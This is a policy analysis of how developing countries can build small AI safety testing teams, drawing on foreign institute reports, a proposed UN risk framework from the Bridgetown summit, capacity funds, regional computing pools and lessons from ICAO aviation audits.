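Chatbot safeguards fall in between, so the team should do a quick check before accepting any of the foreign report's results. The team first confirms that the version and settings in the report match the product people use at home, then repeats 100 of the English questions. If the report gives a failure rate of 2%, the team should see about two failures. Ten would be very unlikely by chance, and would suggest that the company had changed the model or that local customers were getting a different version. If the results match, the team can spend the rest of its time on the local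 languages.

The team should be reluctant to rely on a report if the tester has a financial interest in the result, the summary is too short to show what the test covered, or the harm in question depends on local law or customs. A missing report doesn't mean that a model passed, because an institute may have tested it and kept the result confidential, or may never have tested it.

Under this plan, if the foreign institutes are wrong about a model's ability to help with weapons, the team will be wrong too. The team can reduce this risk by comparing findings from two institutes when both are available, but it will not discover a danger that both have missed.

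### The Partnership on AI's proposals

Dias, writing for the Partnership on AI, proposes five strategies for developing countries that want to check AI systems:

1. Decide what to check, by assessing the country's main AI risks and listing the qualities that its systems should have.
2. Choose suitable methods, such as tests, audits and certificates.
3. Build up skills, computing power, data and funding.
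4. Set criteria through laws, voluntary guidelines or technical standards.
5. Cooperate with other countries, including through a new Global Multistakeholder AI Assurance Network of governments, companies and independent testers.

These strategies are sensible, but a team of five could spend its first year on the first one alone. It would do better to start with an existing list of risks, such as Singapore's catalogue of evaluations or the MIT AI Risk Repository, which covers more than 1,600 risks. It could then ask local doctors, social workers and bank staff what is missing. The team would probably learn more about the country's risks from testing one real product than from a long national assessment.

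Dias suggests that countries with few resources should concentrate on critical uses such as health care and finance. Where testing a system is too difficult, they can start by checking how the organisation behind it works. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, for example, sets out how a company should manage AI risks. Checking a company's procedures is cheaper than testing its model, and can reveal that nobody is responsible for handling complaints. But it can't show whether its chatbot gives safe advice in Hausa, so a clinic should use a certificate in addition to a test, not as a replacement.

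The proposal for another network needs more justification. At the launch in New Delhi, Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras pointed out that several AI safety networks were starting at once, including in Africa, in China and through the UN, and asked them to coordinate. Dias is right that the existing networks leave people out, but small countries already have too few specialists to attend all the meetings on AI. Opening the existing networks to more members would be easier for them.

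### Duplication, dependence and legal powers

One argument against small institutes is that they may duplicate each other's work. CSIS says that institutes can save time and money by coordinating their research, but warns that collaboration takes up staff time. Repeating large general tests can waste substantial resources. Dias reports that when Stanford's HELM project tested 30 models, it paid $38,001 for access to the closed ones and used about 19,500 hours of processor time on the open ones. If 50 countries repeated the exercise, access alone would cost them a total of $1.9 million, and they would learn little beyond Stanford's results.

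Some repetition is still valuable because first results are often wrong. A small institute wastes money by repeating a whole foreign test, but it can usefully repeat 100 of the questions to check whether the result holds at home.

Dependence on donors or developers is harder to avoid. Microsoft promised infrastructure and data to the Global South network, which may one day test Microsoft's systems. Foreign aid pays for much of the research in Nairobi and Cape Town. Funders can influence research without demanding favourable results, because an institute that hopes for a second grant may choose less awkward questions.

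Governments can limit this by paying core salaries themselves, using outside money only for particular projects and, as with audits, agreeing publication terms in advance. Regulators in many countries trust WHO's programme even though it takes fees from the manufacturers it assesses and large donations from foundations. Its assessors work to published standards, and WHO has removed products from the list after finding problems. An institute needs to publish findings its funders dislike before it earns that kind of trust.

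Government money doesn't guarantee independence either. A minister who has just announced a national chatbot may not want to hear that it fails in two languages. An outside grant could help, as long as the institute can publish without the minister's approval.

The biggest problem is a lack of legal power. The EU's AI Office can demand information from developers by law, but most institutes depend on voluntary agreements. A poor country could pass a similar law and still struggle to enforce it. Dias notes that the EU's rules provoked threats of American tariffs, and that most developing countries could not withstand such pressure. American privacy law can also stop companies from giving users' messages to a foreign government that has no suitable treaty with the United States, so an institute investigating a harmful conversation might never see it unless the user kept a copy.

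The team doesn't need new powers for many of the tests in the example. Anyone can question a chatbot that is already on sale. A ministry can make access a condition of buying a product, and it can open its own welfare system to auditors. Existing laws may help with private systems. According to *Toward an African Agenda*, 36 of Africa's 54 countries have data protection laws and 39 have laws on cybersecurity or cybercrime. These laws were not written for AI testing, but a data protection authority may be able to demand a lender's records, which an AI institute could only request.

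To test closed models before release, a small country will still have to rely on institutes with better access. It also needs legislation for private systems that no existing law covers, because guidelines are a poor substitute. In November 2026, India's cybersecurity agency published rules for auditing AI systems, with four levels of risk and no exemptions for small firms whose systems are high-risk or critical. But *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the document does not state its legal basis, when it applies or what happens to organisations that ignore it.

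India's IT minister had promised a consultation paper on AI by early November. The paper might have been a good place to propose clearer powers, but it had still not appeared by 6 December, and the ministry attributed the delay to recent advances in AI models (Hindustan Times, *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*, 2026).

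## The UN risk framework, capacity funds and shared computing

Countries can share safety tests only if they agree on what to measure and somebody pays the testers. Barbados and the United Nations took up both problems at the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November 2026. The summit produced a proposal for a common framework and a call for investment, but accounts of the summit include no funding amounts.

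### Who came to Bridgetown and what they asked for

Mottley and Guterres co-hosted the summit. Global Issues reported beforehand that the organisers expected about 150 participants, some online. According to 谭, more than 250 people took part, from governments, technology companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society. The organisers expected ministers from Norway and Finland, a senior diplomat from the United States and some experts from China. The United States and China, which build most of the leading models, were therefore planning to send people who could report home but probably could not make commitments.

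The organisers planned no negotiated outcome. This saved months of bargaining and prevented any government from blocking the result, but it also left governments with no obligation to act on it. The participants' Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in the Global South's AI capacity. This is much broader than investing in safety, so a development bank could answer the call by financing a data centre that is never used for safety testing.

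According to Xinhua, participants also asked for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, and for shared regional pools of graphics processors that would give every country a basic level of computing power.

Without a negotiated text, each government can describe the outcome in its own way. Finland's communications ministry said the main message was that AI development should be human-centric and well governed, with its benefits shared more evenly, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed*. The Finnish minister, Lulu Ranne, also said the summit had heeded the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, issued by Finland's president and Norway's prime minister. Thirty-two states and the European Commission had signed that call by 20 November. Mottley put more weight on each country's freedom to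 build and use AI on its own terms.

### The six parts of the proposed framework

At the summit, Guterres proposed a multilateral AI risk management framework with six parts, which allAfrica lists. The table adds what each part would probably involve, based partly on his other remarks that week, and what governments would still have to decide.

| Part | What it would probably involve | What is undecided |
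|---|---|---|
| Shared safety measures | Minimum precautions for frontier models | Which models count as frontier models |
| Common approaches to testing | Comparable tests and common terms | Who writes the tests, and in which languages |
| Safeguards and standards | Protections that match the risks found in testing | Who decides that a risk is too high |
| Transparency | Reports of serious incidents and near misses | Whether developers must report, and who may read the reports |
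| Independent evaluation and oversight | Someone other than the developer checks advanced models | Who does it, and how they get access |
| Support for countries | Money, training and tools | Who pays |

Common testing would be the cheapest part to start. A shared definition of "refusal", for example, would have cost almost nothing and made the results of the Hausa and Yoruba studies comparable. In July, Guterres told the Global Dialogue that when countries align their testing, "safety travels with the technology", according to the United Nations.

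Incident reports would probably help small countries most, because a country with few AI systems sees few failures of its own. If a clinic chatbot in Kenya misunderstood a common phrase for a medical emergency, a ministry in Malawi could check for the same fault before buying the product. Developers would reasonably worry about lawsuits and about criminals reading about unfixed flaws. Governments could address the second worry by delaying publication until a fix is ready.

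Independent evaluation is the hardest part because developers can now grant or refuse access as they like. A common framework could help by specifying what evaluators need, such as a minimum number of days of access and a version of the model without its filters, but someone would still have to make the companies comply.

### Legal status and the one-year target

Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said before the summit that the framework is "not a treaty, it's not regulation" and described it as something countries could use to build their own safety infrastructure. The United States already has a voluntary document of this kind, the AI Risk Management Framework, which its standards agency published in 2023. Many organisations use it, although most are not legally required to.

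Guterres seems to want more than a voluntary framework. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council the day after the summit that companies must be accountable, and that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the makers to account. In all three fields, governments did this with binding law. A regulator can ground an aircraft or take a drug off the market, but a voluntary framework gives nobody that power over an AI model. Governments could add the power later by writing the framework into their own laws or purchase contracts, so adopting a voluntary framework now does not rule out binding rules later. But a country should not assume that adopting the framework gives it any power over a developer.

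The timetable is also loose. At the close of the summit, Guterres called on member states to "begin discussions". In a speech the same day, he called for the framework to be developed "within the next year", according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and member states had not yet chosen the successor who will inherit the deadline.

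A year is short by UN standards. Governments agreed in September 2024 to create the UN Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, but did not settle how the two would work until August 2025. A framework for testing frontier models raises harder questions. The Dialogue's 2027 session in New York would be a natural place to present a first version, perhaps covering only common terms and incident reports.

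### The Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building

In 2024 the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI recommended a global fund to "put a floor under the AI divide". The fund would be independently governed, take money and in-kind contributions from governments and companies, and use them to provide shared computing, data, models and testing tools. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Guterres set a target of $3 billion for such a fund and pointed out that this was less than 1% of one large technology company's annual revenue.

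The fund is still only a proposal. Guterres mentioned it again at the Bridgetown summit, but accounts of the summit report no pledges, although the organisers had hoped for some. He has not announced who would sit on the fund's board or what share of its money would go to safety. The fund could spend money through the UN's existing capacity-building network. That network has 27 centres of excellence in five regions, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026).

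*Unlocking AI Capacity in Low-and Middle-Income Countries (LMICs)* (Kerimi, 2025), a policy brief for a group of think tanks that advises the G20, also favours combining money with contributions in kind, such as data, computing power and skills. Contributions in kind may be easier to get, but they are harder to value. A cloud company can count free computing at its list price even if the chips would otherwise have stood idle. The computing also usually runs on the donor's servers, which is awkward for a tester who wants to examine the donor's model. Money is better for paying evaluators, since cloud credits can't cover their salaries.

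### How $3 billion compares with the need

Britain's AI Security Institute received about $65 million in 2025, so $3 billion would fund an institute of that size for 46 years. Each of the 134 members of the Group of 77 would get about $22 million from an equal split. Over five years, that is $4.5 million a year, or 7% of the British institute's budget.

This would not pay for a British-style institute in every country, but few of them need one. A team of five evaluators, at a total cost of $75,000 each, costs $375,000 a year. A team in every Group of 77 country would cost about $50 million a year, which is less than the British institute receives. Over five years, all 134 teams would use about 8% of the fund. (The average hides large differences in pay and in the size of team each country needs.)

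The share reserved for safety may matter more than the size of the fund. India's AI mission gave 0.2% of its budget to "Safe and Trusted AI". If the fund did the same, safety would get $6 million, enough to pay teams of five in 16 countries for one year. If 10% were reserved for safety, a fund that raised only $2.5 billion could pay for all 134 teams for five years.

Donors could also start without the fund. For about $2 million a year, a foundation could pay for teams in five countries, with a little left over for tokens and travel. It would need to commit for several years, because a good evaluator is unlikely to leave a secure job for a one-year grant.

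### Regional pools of processors

A shared pool of chips would give researchers computing power that no single small country could justify buying. Nobody has announced how large the pools will be. If a modern AI chip rents for $3 an hour, running it all year costs about $26,000, and running a pool of 1,000 costs about $26 million a year. That would give each of Africa's 54 countries the equivalent of 18 chips around the clock, while the team that adapted a small model to Hausa used two.

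Such a pool would be far too small to train a frontier model, but large enough to adapt open-weight models to local languages and study how they behave. It would help very little with testing closed models, which run on the developer's chips. Free tokens from developers would be more useful to a ministry testing a commercial chatbot, as long as the developer could not see the test questions and train on them.

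The members of a pool also have to decide how to divide its computing time. The EU and a group of European countries jointly paid for LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland. An EU body controls half of its computing time, and the countries divide the rest in proportion to what they paid. This is fair among rich countries, but the same rule in a Caribbean or Pacific pool would give the poorest members the least.

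Another problem for safety testers is that they often need a lot of computing at short notice. An evaluator investigating a dangerous fault in a widely used model cannot wait three weeks in a queue, as a researcher training a speech model can. A pool meant to serve safety should therefore keep some time free for urgent tests, even though its managers will dislike having idle chips.

Location also matters, because a host country needs reliable electricity and engineers, and its government could cut off the other members in a dispute. Renting computing power from several companies would avoid dependence on one host, but foreign governments could still restrict the service. Regional pools would make poorer countries less dependent on any single supplier, but those countries would still import nearly all the chips.

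### China's offers

In September 2024 China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, presented an AI capacity-building plan for developing countries at the UN. The plan covers infrastructure, industry, data and safety, and includes ten training programmes by the end of 2025. With 30 places on each, the programmes could train about 300 people, or roughly two for each Group of 77 country.

This is a small number, but training addresses a more serious shortage than chips do. A government choosing whom to send can usefully ask what the course teaches. Officials who learn only to use Chinese products will return as better customers for those products, while officials who learn to write and run tests can test any company's model, including a Chinese one. The same applies to courses that American companies and Western aid agencies pay for.

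A country can accept offers from both sides, but it should be more careful about equipment than about courses. A data centre ties the country to one supplier for years, whereas an official who has taken a course in Shanghai can take the next one in London.

### Whether computing power is the main shortage

The UN Scientific Panel's brief on capacity building, published the day before the summit, gives reasons to spend less on chips. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports the Panel's finding that data and the rules for managing it have the highest reuse value but attract the least investment. The Panel adds that teams can adapt language models at modest cost by using open models, rented computing and carefully chosen local data.

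This is because an hour of chip time can be used only once, while thousands of researchers can use the same collection of Hausa medical conversations, and use it again when a better model comes out. The next table compares what $1 million would buy at the prices in the examples above, with graders paid $5 an hour.

| Spending | What $1 million buys | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | 38 chips for a year | Only the models and results |
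| Local graders | Grades for 2.4 million chatbot answers | Graded examples, which can also be used to check AI graders |
| Evaluators | 13 people for a year | Skills, for as long as the people stay |

Nobody needs 2.4 million graded answers in one language, so the money could cover many languages, though part of it would go to writing good questions.

The case for data is a little weaker for safety than for AI in general, because a regional body would have to keep some test questions private and write new ones from time to time. Conversations from real clinics also contain private information, which is one reason the Panel mentions rules for managing data as well as the data itself.

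Far more governments need to test chatbots in local languages than to study the internals of large open-weight models. Such testing mostly takes questions and graders, so a safety fund should pay for people and data first. It should rent chips as projects need them, since a lack of computing power is still the main obstacle for researchers who study model internals.

The Panel is less convincing when it suggests that countries can avoid many AI risks by developing narrower systems or adapting open-weight models. Narrow systems do avoid some risks, since a program that only recognises crop diseases can't write malware, but they can still be faulty, as was the model that scored Latin American children for risk. A country's choice of software also does not stop attacks from abroad. The Panel does say that frontier models need effective guardrails before and during deployment, and most countries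 will depend on others to provide those guardrails.

### What made aviation audits work

The UN has experience in aviation of trying to raise safety standards in countries with very different resources. Under a 1944 treaty, each country supervises its own airlines according to common standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, helps governments agree on the standards but can't fine a country or ground an aircraft.

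In the mid-1990s, ICAO assessed a country's supervision of aviation only if its government asked, and kept the results confidential. In 1999 it began compulsory audits of all its members. Its auditors asked each country the same questions about matters such as laws, inspectors' training and airline licensing. In 2006, members agreed that ICAO would publish the results and name any country that refused to allow this.

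Thailand shows how the pressure works. In 2015, auditors found serious problems in how its government certified airlines, and ICAO published a warning. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating. Thailand set up a new aviation authority, hired British specialists and examined its airlines again. ICAO lifted the warning in October 2017.

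The audit identified Thailand's safety problems, but the threat to its tourist trade gave it a strong reason to pay to fix them. Eritrea, which had much less air traffic to lose, stayed on ICAO's list of serious concerns for years. Small countries also need practical help. The Pacific Aviation Safety Office, based in Vanuatu, supplies inspectors to island states too small to employ enough of their own. A shared team of AI evaluators could work the same way.

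This record supports a framework with common questions, published answers and help for countries that do badly. It also suggests that the framework will have limited effect if ignoring it has no consequences. Large buyers could apply some pressure by refusing to buy AI products that lack an independent test report. The pressure should fall mainly on companies, because a ministry in a poor country can't fix a frontier model the way Thailand fixed its aviation authority.

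ICAO's audits also have an important gap, because they examine governments and not aircraft. The United States scored well, yet its regulator had let Boeing's own staff do much of the checking of the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, killing 346 people. After the second crash, China and Ethiopia grounded the model before the United States did. Other countries had good reason to rely on American certification most of the time, but they also needed to be able to stop. The same would be true of a common system for testing AI, especially if evaluators depended on developers for most of their evidence.

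The audits' effect on accidents is hard to measure because aircraft, engines and pilot training improved over the same period. Much of the safety of a flight in a poor country comes from work the manufacturer did elsewhere. Much of the safety of an AI model used there likewise comes from its developer's work elsewhere, but the model can behave differently in another language.

### Objections from governments and companies

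An AFP news agency report in The Express Tribune calls international regulation of AI "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead. This is a strong objection to the parts of the framework that cover frontier models. If neither government makes its companies open their models to outside evaluators, a UN text will not make them do so.

But the other parts do not need both powers. Countries can agree on common terms, share reports of failures in their own hospitals and pay for one another's training without permission from the United States or China. They could also write the framework into their purchasing rules. If all 32 signatories of the Norwegian and Finnish call asked suppliers for the same evidence, a developer would have reason to prepare it once, and a smaller country could ask for a copy.

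American companies have offered self-regulation as an alternative. In September 2026, President Trump hosted technology executives who agreed to a voluntary code of conduct on AI safety, which The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes as focused mainly on self-regulation. Such a code is quick to adopt, and the companies know their models best. Earlier that month, Guterres had discussed proposals for developers to pause. He said that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). His point about verification applies to any voluntary code.

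The companies disagree about regulation. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman appealed to the UN in September to regulate AI, and Altman warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI", according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). The heads of Nvidia and Meta want development to continue at full speed. All of them have commercial interests. Nvidia sells the chips, and large developers can afford to comply with rules that might keep smaller rivals out. Governments should judge the arguments on their merits, and could reduce the risk of shutting out smaller developers by applying the most expensive requirements only to frontier models.

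Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the summit by video that AI was in some ways moving faster than "the speed of safety", but that its spread in the Global South needed to speed up. Microsoft would profit from faster adoption, though many governments in the South also want it. They could fairly object to a framework that made them wait for tests nobody had the staff to run. A sensible reply is to let the amount of testing depend on how the tool will be used. For example, a ministry could let its staff try a translation tool after a day of checks, and spend several weeks testing a chatbot that advises parents of sick children.

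Some governments may also fear that a common framework will become another set of foreign rules. Guterres said in Bridgetown that no single model fits every country, and Gill's description leaves each government free to choose what it adopts. That freedom protects countries from unsuitable rules, but lets those with the most powerful developers adopt nothing. Poorer countries would gain more from a framework that let them choose how to supervise AI at home but set strict disclosure rules for frontier developers, though the governments that host those developers are the least likely to accept such rules.
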